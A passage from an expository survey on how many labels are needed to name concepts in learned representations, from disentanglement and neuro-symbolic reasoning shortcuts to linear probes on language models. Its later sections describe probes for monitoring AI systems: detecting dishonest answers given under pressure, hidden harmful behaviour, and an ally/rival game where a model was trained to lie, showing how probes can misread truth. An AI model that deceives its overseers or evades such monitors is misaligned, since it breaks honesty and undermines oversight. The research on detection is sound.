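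With the better representation, 20 examples, or 200 annotations, were enough to match practically all the factors to their names. R² was 0.72 at that point and took up to 100 examples to reach its limit of 0.77. When the researchers fitted splines instead of straight lines, R² lagged further behind the matching. With 20 examples, the matching error was only 0.02, but R² was 0.53 and eventually rose to 0.79.

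Naming a factor takes fewer labels than measuring it, because naming only requires the right coordinate to stand out from the others, while measuring requires an accurate function. To guarantee the right match, the error in the coefficients must be below 50 per cent of their size. Reducing the error to 5 per cent would take a hundred times as many examples, because n is proportional to 1/E² in the formula.

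The difference is larger for rendered images of objects with varying positions, rotations, colours and lighting. A neural network used for both matching and prediction on the CITRIS-VAE representation made almost no matching errors with 100 examples. Its predictions had an R² of 0.42 with 100 examples, 0.59 with 1,000 and 0.65 with 10,000. It took about a hundred times as much computing as the group lasso, which had a matching error of 0.03 with 100 examples.

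*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) also measures how well classifiers can predict factors from a learned code. On Shapes3D, classifiers using the new method's code reached 89.0 per cent of the accuracy with 100 labelled examples that they had with 10,000. The figure for the strongest earlier method was 86.3 per cent.

The order can reverse when the factors are poorly separated. With iVAE, R² had nearly reached its limit of only 0.28 at 100 examples, but one name in five was still wrong, and 2 per cent were still wrong at 1,000 examples. The researchers defined the right match as the one with the strongest correlations on test data, so a coordinate could receive the right name and still measure the concept poorly. More labels could settle which name fits best, but measuring the concept well would require a better representation.

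### Tests on real measurements

Fokkema and colleagues used only simulated or rendered data, for which the generating programs gave exact factor values. Tests on real data are harder because someone has to know the true factors. *CausalVerse* (2025) notes that real data sets in this field lack annotated causal factors, and offers realistic simulations instead.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided the problem by building a physical system with known settings. A light with adjustable red, green and blue levels shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera and several sensors, so the true factors are the three colour levels and the two filter angles. Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families: those that rely on interventions, those that rely on several views of the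 same factors, and those that rely on sequences over time. None recovered the factors consistently.

The method based on interventions used 60,000 images. Its coordinates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true factors on images from a simulator of the apparatus, but only 0.29 on real images. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. The method based on several views failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one view was a sensor reading that almost perfectly tracked the second angle.

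A simple model trained with labels reliably recovered all five settings, so the images did contain the missing information. The failures came from the unlabelled stage, before any names were matched. If that stage does no better on a company's own data, 20 labelled examples are unlikely to be enough, and the results for iVAE suggest that even 1,000 could leave some names wrong.

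## Concepts learned from task answers: ruling out wrong assignments

When unlabelled data do not separate the factors well, the answers to a task can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a company replies the same day to every message that is angry or urgent, and its records show which messages got a same-day reply. A neural network predicts whether each of two concepts, "angry" and "urgent", is present in a message, and a fixed rule gives the answer "reply today" if either is. Training compares only this answer with the records, so nobody has to label a message as angry or urgent. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic because a neural network supplies the concepts and symbolic logic computes the answer from them.

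The network can get every answer right and still have the concepts wrong. If it marks angry messages as urgent and urgent ones as angry, the rule still gives the same answers. This is a reasoning shortcut, and it does no harm until someone reuses the concepts, for example to send angry messages to a manager. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights, and learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. If an ambulance reuses these concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may not stop for pedestrians.

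*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. Swapping the two concepts in "angry or urgent" leaves the answer unchanged, so the answers can't show which concept is which.

### Counting the possible assignments

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count how many assignments of concepts fit the answers. They assume that the training data contain no errors and include every combination of concepts. Let S_y be the set of combinations that lead to answer y, and |S_y| the number of combinations in it. The network can turn each true combination in S_y into any member of S_y without changing the answer. Multiplying the options over all combinations and answers gives the number of solutions:

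∏ |S_y|^|S_y|.

Under the company's rule, one combination (neither angry nor urgent) leads to "no", and the other three lead to "yes". That leaves 1¹ × 3³ = 27 solutions, of which one is correct, and more messages would not reduce that number.

Some of the 27 merge different combinations, for example by marking every angry or urgent message as both. A second network that has to reconstruct the input from the concepts can rule these out, because it needs a different code for each combination. The number of solutions falls to

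∏ |S_y|!,

which is 1! × 3! = 6 for the company's rule. One of the six is the swap of "angry" and "urgent". People could undo a swap by renaming the concepts after training, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that renaming cannot recover concepts that the network has merged.

Now suppose a clerk labels all the concepts for ν_y different combinations in each set S_y. The number of solutions becomes

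- ∏ |S_y|^(|S_y| − ν_y) with answers and labels
- ∏ (|S_y| − ν_y)! with answers, labels and reconstruction

With reconstruction, the last combination for each answer needs no label, because only one code is left for it.

These formulas count deterministic solutions, in which the network always maps a given true combination to the same learned one. A network can also split probability between concepts, for example by giving "angry" and "urgent" 50 per cent each. But in this setting every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if only one deterministic solution remains, there are no other optimal solutions.

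### Three bits and their parity

The paper's test case has three bits, and the answer is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Each answer comes from four of the eight combinations. Answers alone therefore leave 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, and reconstruction reduces this to 4! × 4! = 576. Small networks trained on the task learned shortcuts both with and without reconstruction.

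Labels reduce the number as follows, if half of them go to combinations with each parity:

| Labelled combinations | Solutions, answers and labels | Solutions with reconstruction too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Narrowing the solutions to one takes six labelled combinations, or 18 annotations, with reconstruction and all eight combinations without it. The six must include three of each parity, because four of one and two of the other would leave two solutions. If examples are drawn at random and all combinations are equally common, collecting such a set takes between 11 and 12 examples on average.

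### Structure in place of labels

There are so many solutions because the network doesn't have to treat a bit the same way in different combinations. It can use one code for 110 and an unrelated code for 111, so labeling the first gives little information about the second.

Suppose instead that each learned bit matches one true bit, and only the order and signs are unknown. Of the 48 possible combinations of order and signs, the answers leave 24, because reversing an odd number of bits would change the parity. The paper does not work out how many labels this case needs, but the earlier method for fully annotated examples applies. Three examples are enough:

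| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Example C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As before, this works because no two columns are equal or opposite. With only two examples, at least two of the three columns would be equal or opposite. Swapping their bits, and reversing both signs if the columns are opposite, would then leave every label and parity unchanged.

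The difference grows quickly with the number of bits. For k bits, each parity has 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations, so an unrestricted network with reconstruction needs 2ᵏ − 2 labelled examples. A network with one learned bit per true bit needs only 1 + log₂ k (rounded up), as shown earlier.

| Bits | Labelled examples, unrestricted network | Labelled examples, one learned bit per true bit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
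| 10 | 1,022 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 6 |

With structure in the model, the number of labels needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, rather than with the number of combinations.

Building more structure into the network can remove the need for labels. If the same network reads each bit separately, any reversal applies to all three bits and changes the parity, so only the correct solution is left. In their later analysis, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the same parity task with three neuro-symbolic methods and kept 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All the unrestricted models had learned shortcuts, but none of the models that kept the bits separate had.

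This result depends on the task. With two bits, reversing both leaves the parity unchanged, so one shortcut survives and someone has to label an example. Separate processing also requires an input with separate parts, such as two digits side by side. Anger and urgency may come from the same words in a message, so a program can't separate them by cutting the message in two.

### When the training data leave out combinations

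Even when the concepts are kept separate, a network can learn the wrong meanings for them if the training data cover too few combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule adds them. Training uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs and never combines an even digit with an odd one. Ignoring order, the even pairs are 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 gets all four sums right.

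In principle, one label would correct all five even digits. If the network reads 4 correctly, the sum 4+6 = 10 determines 6, the sum 4+8 = 12 determines 8, and the other two sums then determine 0 and 2. Adding the pair 4+4 = 8 to the training data would have the same effect without a concept label, but more images of 4+6 would not help. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) similarly reports that background knowledge improved results only when it resolved an ambiguity that the task answers had left open.

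In practice, labels for two digits did not have this effect. When Marconato and colleagues supplied labels for the digits 4 and 9, the F1 score for the concepts stayed near zero with two of the three methods and reached only 0.22 with the third. When they also added a penalty that pushes the network to use all ten digits equally often, the scores rose to 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42. The counting argument applies only to networks that fit all the answers and labels, and training may not produce such a network. For example, DeepProbLog, one of the two methods that scored near zero, had an F1 score of only 0.85 on the sums when it was trained with the labels but without the penalty.

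### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, spread a few labels over all the concepts instead. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the image at a point in space. The average embedding of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c is

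exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_j‖²),

where p_c is the prototype of c and the sum runs over all the competing concepts. If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and all other prototypes are far away, the image is a 4 with probability 0.88.

Training still uses the rule and the answers, but each adjustment to an image's embedding now also depends on the nearby prototypes. In an ordinary network, the labelled examples don't directly affect how the embeddings of unlabelled images change.

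They tested prototypes on MNIST-EvenOdd and two other tasks. Kand-Logic asks whether three images of coloured shapes follow a common pattern, and BDD-OIA asks what a car should do in a real traffic scene. With DeepProbLog, the F1 scores for the concepts were:

| Task | Labelled examples | No concept labels | Labels used for pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
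| Kand-Logic | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The pretrained networks learned from the same labelled examples before training on the answers, and on the first two tasks they also had over 150 altered copies of those examples.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the choice of examples to label mattered more than the number of labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set, about 3,360 labels if the 16 pairs are equally common, but DeepProbLog scored only 0.01. With prototypes and ten labels, one for each digit, it scored 0.96.

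On Kand-Logic, prototypes added little to pretraining, and much of the improvement came from giving the network separate branches for shape and colour. The pretrained network scored 0.91 with these branches and 0.58 without them. The network without concept labels got only half the answers right, no better than guessing, so its poor concepts came from a failure to learn the task rather than a reasoning shortcut.

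With DeepProbLog on Kand-Logic, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept was unlabelled and to 0.42 when two were. An unlabelled concept can't be named by elimination here, because the program has no group for it and starts its prototype at a random point near the average of the others.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept. It criticises the earlier method for needing a hand-made training objective for every task and proposes a replacement.

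### When the embeddings do not form clusters

The theory behind the prototypes assumes that the embeddings form separate clusters, with all images of a concept closer to one prototype than to any other, though before labelling that prototype may be the wrong one. A label on a single 4 then settles the meaning of every 4, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that this leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every 4 would. If half the 4s lie nearest to the prototype for 9, the label does not settle the meaning of that half, and the network may read those images as whatever digits make the sums correct.

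The traffic scenes in BDD-OIA fit this assumption poorly. Each of the 126 labelled images had 21 yes-or-no annotations, or 2,646 in all, but the concept score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An ordinary network that used the same labels throughout training reached 0.11. Prototypes also reduced the accuracy of the driving decisions from 77 to 63 per cent. The 2,646 annotations do not include the labels used to train the object detector that first processed the images.

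Part of the difficulty is that the concepts depend on more than what is visible. Two images both show pedestrians crossing in front of the car, but only one has the label "person". In the other, the car is stopping for a red light, so the annotators did not count the pedestrians as a reason to stop. Embeddings that group images by appearance would put the two together. Some concepts are also rare, and one appears in only 100 of 16,080 training images.

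Far more labels improved the concepts, but only partly. In the later 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA from 0.39 to 0.61, while its score on the driving decisions fell from 0.71 to 0.68. (These scores are not comparable with the earlier study's, where DeepProbLog without concept labels had a concept score of 0.08.) A network trained with full concept labels and no driving decisions reached a concept score of only 0.60. Scores for the concepts needed for left turns remained poor because many images that showed those concepts were annotated as lacking them.

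## Probes on language models: orienting an internal direction

A language model learns from ordinary text, without labels for concepts such as truth or anger. Researchers look for these concepts in its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, each list has 1,536 numbers.

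A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. A probe for anger should give angry messages higher totals than calm ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a message lies. Researchers usually learn the weights from labelled examples, which determine both the direction and which end of it means "angry". If they can find the direction without labels, they need labels only to decide which end is which.

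A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. They wanted a method that could work even on questions whose answers people cannot judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, and the method does not require anyone to know which.

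The most obvious difference between the two statements is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. A probe then converts each statement's activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

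[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could make this term zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights turns every probability p into 1 − p, so a probe that assigned high probabilities to true statements now assigns them low ones. If the probabilities in each pair add up to 1, the loss stays the same. If their sum is only close to 1, the loss can change slightly. That change depends on whether the sum is above or below 1, not on which statement is true, so more questions cannot determine the correct sign.

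### How researchers set the sign

Burns and colleagues tried both signs of the direction on each labelled test set and reported the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten data sets, this accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7 per cent.

This rule raises the average score for guessing above 50 per cent, because a direction that is right 30 per cent of the time counts as 70 per cent accurate. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) sets the sign in the same way. In its tests, random directions averaged 64 per cent, contrast-consistent search 71 per cent and probes trained on labels 87 per cent. So the unlabelled method found some information about truth, but less than a comparison with 50 per cent would suggest. Using such a probe would also require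 setting its sign before seeing the test answers. By the earlier count for a majority vote, that takes about 31 random labels at 70 per cent agreement.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to set the sign without labels, though only as a possibility in principle. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is also false. Whichever side the probe puts that combined statement on is therefore the false side. This requires the model to represent combined statements correctly.

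One could also label easy questions and use the resulting sign on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues tested a probe trained on Amazon reviews on other data sets, its accuracy averaged 71.8 per cent, which suggests that a similar direction works for many tasks. But if they chose the better sign separately for each test set, as their general rule implies, this figure does not show that the same sign works across data sets.

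### The main axis of paired differences

Fry and colleagues show that the final answer in contrast-consistent search depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair. A simpler method takes the first principal component of these differences, which is the axis along which they are largest overall. In their tests this axis was 73 per cent accurate, slightly better than contrast-consistent search.

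Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves exactly what such an axis leaves undetermined. The paper uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair i, let dᵢ be the activations of the true sentence minus those of the false one. The main axis depends only on the sum

d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ.

Swapping "true" and "false" in pair i changes dᵢ to −dᵢ. Since (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ, the sum stays the same, and so does the axis, no matter how many pairs are swapped. Deciding which end of the axis means "true" then takes only one bit.

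Other probes use the average difference between true and false statements, which does depend on the labels. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their average is (2.5, 1). If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes (-2, -1) and the average becomes (0.5, 0), which points in another direction. The main axis is the same in both cases.

Vicidomini avoids calling the whole method unsupervised, because someone had to know the facts to write the pairs. Writing the question pairs of Burns and colleagues takes less knowledge, since a person can attach both answers to "Are cats mammals?" without knowing which is right.

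With 45 pairs of common facts, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for a full probe trained on the labels. Vicidomini tested both on pairs not used to fit them. Writing the 45 pairs had already supplied the labels for the full probe, so using only one bit of them saved no human work here and lowered the AUROC.

Choosing the layer also used labels, because Vicidomini picked the one with the highest AUROC. Choosing among 29 layers can take up to 4.9 bits (log₂ 29), more than choosing the sign. When Vicidomini swapped the labels at random and repeated the whole procedure, the average AUROC was 0.588 instead of 0.5, which shows how much searching over layers can inflate the AUROC.

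The axis was less accurate on harder material. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection that includes obscure facts, its AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.854 for the full probe. The model completed only 32 per cent of a sample of these facts correctly. On a mix of pairs from CounterFact and another collection, TruthfulQA, the axis fell to 0.638, while the full probe scored 0.841. Choosing the right sign cannot close this gap, because no single axis fitted the mixed material well.

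### Negated statements reverse the sign

The sign of a direction can be right for one kind of statement and wrong for another. Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative statements and tested it on new facts. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet." An AUROC of 0.079 means that a randomly chosen false negated statement scored higher than a randomly chosen true one about 92 per cent of the time.

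A formula explains why this is different from having no information. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that if the scores of both classes follow bell curves,

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the positive class's average score minus the negative class's, divided by their typical standard deviation. The formula gives an SNR of about 2.9 for the affirmative statements and −2.0 for the negated ones. Reversing the direction changes the sign of the SNR and turns an AUROC of 0.079 into 0.921. A few labels on negated statements would reveal the problem, but no number of labels on affirmative statements would.

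The reversal is only partial. The direction from false to true for negated statements is about 115 degrees from the one for affirmative statements, while exact opposites would be 180 degrees apart. Vicidomini therefore added the two directions, and the sum had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. This method needs labelled examples of both affirmative and negated statements.

Adding negated statements to the pairs without labelling them as negated does not help. Suppose an affirmative difference and a negated difference have equal length and lie at 115 degrees to each other. The main axis ignores signs, so it follows the longer of two results, the one from adding the differences or the one from subtracting them. At this angle subtracting gives the longer result, and its direction accounts for about 71 per cent of the total variation. Vicidomini found this pattern in the model, where the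 main axis of mixed pairs almost matched the subtracted direction. On this axis, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated, so either choice of sign is wrong for one of the two kinds.

A probe may fail on negated statements even when its training data includes some. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which this happened. It also reports the criticism that a probe may follow something other than truth, such as what most people believe.

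### Why learning a direction takes more labels

Choosing a direction's sign means picking one of two options, while learning the direction means estimating a weight for every activation. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose true and false statements form two round clouds in 1,536 dimensions. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 apart.

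If the direction is already known except for its sign, two labels give the right sign 99.8 per cent of the time, and the probe then has an AUROC of 0.998. A simple way to learn the direction itself from n labels is to measure each example from the midpoint between the true and false clouds, reverse the false examples, and average them with the true ones. The average combines a signal of length 2 in the right direction with a random error of length about √(1536/n). With ten labels, the error is about 12.4, six times as long as the signal. The AUROC would be about 0.58 with two labels, 0.67 with ten, 0.90 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000.

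Real activations can be easier to learn from because they vary much more in some directions than in others, and directions with almost no variation contribute little error. Pairs of nearly identical sentences can also help, since subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes most of what they share. In an earlier experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a single contrast pair to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour.

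When unlabelled examples are plentiful, it makes sense to find the direction from them and save the labels for the sign. Țifrea and colleagues prove that for two bell-shaped clusters, no method of combining labelled and unlabelled data can improve by more than a constant factor on the better of two simpler approaches, which are learning from the labels alone and using the labels only for the sign. On real data, however, they found that combined methods could do better than either approach.

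Another approach is to find many candidate directions in advance, so that labels are only needed to pick one. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels, tries to do this by rewriting activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If one of 16,000 features matched the concept exactly, picking it would take about 14 bits of information (log₂ 16,000), far less than estimating thousands of weights.

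Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with probes on autoencoder features added to the options. Adding these probes did not improve average performance at any training size. It also did not help when one class was rare, and the probes did no better than ordinary ones when some labels were wrong.

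The features often didn't match the human concepts closely. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on French translations. The automatically generated names could also be wrong. A language model had described the best feature for recognising places in Italy, which had an AUROC of 0.989, as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors. A few labelled places would have corrected that name, but a feature that didn't match the concept had to be replaced.

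### Training with a handful of positive examples

People who monitor AI systems may have very few examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study the case in which a model behaves well thousands of times and badly only a few times. They use spam emails and dishonest answers that a model gave under pressure as substitutes for the bad behaviour.

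The spam probes were trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and 1,750 ordinary emails, and the dishonesty probes on 1 to 10 dishonest answers and 340 honest ones. Across the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

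Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If a probe uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative example, the variance of its error is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. More negatives cannot reduce it below 0.2, because the five positives alone contribute that much. With a hundred positives, the variance is already small, so halving it matters less.

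A probe trained on ten positives and 1,750 negatives still uses 1,760 labels. A company could avoid most of the labelling by assuming that ordinary outputs are negative, but any undetected bad behaviour among them would then be mislabelled.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with this generated spam raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling the positives worked best. Using ten or twenty times as many usually made the probes worse. People who read the generated emails found that some were very similar to one another.

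Spam is an easy test, because language models already recognise it well. Tyagi and Heimersheim also removed emails that the model misclassified when asked directly, so the results apply only to emails the model could already classify correctly. They warn that success here does not guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. The benefit of extra negatives also transferred poorly to spam text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, the AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent fell by 3 percentage points.

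### How many examples a useful probe needs

A few real examples can improve a probe trained on artificial ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used examples written by GPT-4o to train probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Adding 32 examples of the kind of conversation the probes would monitor improved them significantly. Even with 256 such examples, starting from the artificial ones helped. GPT-4o also labelled the added examples, and people checked some of its labels.

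Probes that average their scores over all tokens worked best with small training sets, while probes that weight some tokens more heavily needed more examples. The average AUROC on new data sets was above 0.91, but at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent the best probe detected only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations. A prompted or specially trained language model detected up to 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a model that needs more compute.

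More labels still help after the sign is clear. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six models to predict when a model needs an external tool. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 labelled examples, and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900. None of the probes trained on 90 examples had the wrong sign, so the other 810 labels improved the direction.

The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how varied the concept is. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The probes were trained on 10 to 590 artificial conversations and tested on 14 other sets of conversations to estimate how many examples gave half of the total improvement. The median was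 22 examples for each of the first two concepts and 164 for following instructions.

When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, all three cases were about equally easy to learn, and probes needed a median of 7 to 11 artificial examples to get half the improvement. The cases differed more in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others, with an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. Learning to detect one way a model fails to follow instructions, such as refusing a harmless request, does not teach a probe much about another, such as repeating its answer to an earlier question.

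Checkervarty turns this into a rough formula. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation and the transfer AUROC is T, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of one kind. With perfect transfer (T = 1), the multiplier is 1. If transfer is no better than guessing (T = 0.5), it is K, because each kind has to be learned separately. For instructions, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured multiplier was about 5. For harmful replies, with four kinds and T = 0.86, it gives 1.8, close to the measured value of about 2. Someone planning a probe could therefore generate a small set of each kind, measure the transfer, and use the result to decide roughly how many more examples to collect.

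These counts exclude the labelled examples used to decide when to stop training. Checkervarty used 1,908 of these for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instructions, so even the probes trained on ten examples relied on hundreds of other labels.

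## Choosing examples on which competing meanings disagree

A probe can learn from hundreds of correct labels and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants a probe for true statements, but the user in the labelled examples agrees with every true statement and disagrees with every false one. "The statement is true" and "the user agrees with it" then match the labels equally well. This problem is called aliasing, and adding more examples of the same kind can't resolve it.

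A single example on which competing meanings disagree can distinguish between them. If two fixed candidates remain, such as two finished probes, a correct label on a true statement that the user rejects rules out one of them. If labellers sometimes make mistakes, it takes a few such labels, as it does to settle a sign. When such examples are as rare as the rarest categories discussed earlier, finding one by random sampling may take hundreds of labels.

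### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that makes aliasing easy to see. The system prompt gives a language model the value of a secret flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which value changes on every trial.

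Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial. In the example below, the flag is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | Meaning | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer the model actually gives | depends on the model | depends on the model |

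On ally trials, the truth and action labels are always equal, so training a probe for truth on these trials gives the same probe as training one for action. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping positives and negatives changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and action on rival trials must sum to one, regardless of the model.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for action. The activations still contained the information about truth, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on them. The first probe's low score for truth is therefore not evidence that the model had learned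 to hide it. Reversing that probe's sign would not have fixed it, because this would have spoiled its ranking of the ally trials.

Jayabahu points out limits to the comparison. The mixed probe learned from 700 trials and the ally probe from about 350. Without a comparison using equal numbers, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. It also needed labelled trials on which the model was supposed to lie, and people monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying may have no such trials.

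The prompt also states the flag's value, so the mixed probe may just be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was then no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This makes copying a less likely explanation, but no model lied reliably in that version.

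Aliasing does not always lead to the wrong meaning. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, and their probes, trained on ally trials, scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. The training labels can't show in advance which meaning a probe will learn.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Two probes can also pass the same test and then disagree. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B system prompts that told it in different ways how to treat rivals. For each of 14 of these prompts, Jayabahu trained a new probe on that prompt's ally trials and compared it with a frozen probe trained on a reference prompt's ally trials.

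The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The largest gap was on one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that prompt correctly, so testing on ally trials would not have shown which to trust.

Much of the difference between the refitted probes' scores must have come from the probes themselves. The model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate under two prompts, 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under the first and 0.080 under the second. Without the lying rates, the scores could suggest that some prompts reverse how the model represents truth.

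Freezing a probe can also give worse results. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated flag to the version with queues, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 on one model, while probes refitted for the new task reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting scores for both frozen and refitted probes before attributing a difference to the model.

### Lie detectors that follow obedience

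Published lie detectors have similar problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples in which truth conflicts with another property. In one test, the task is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

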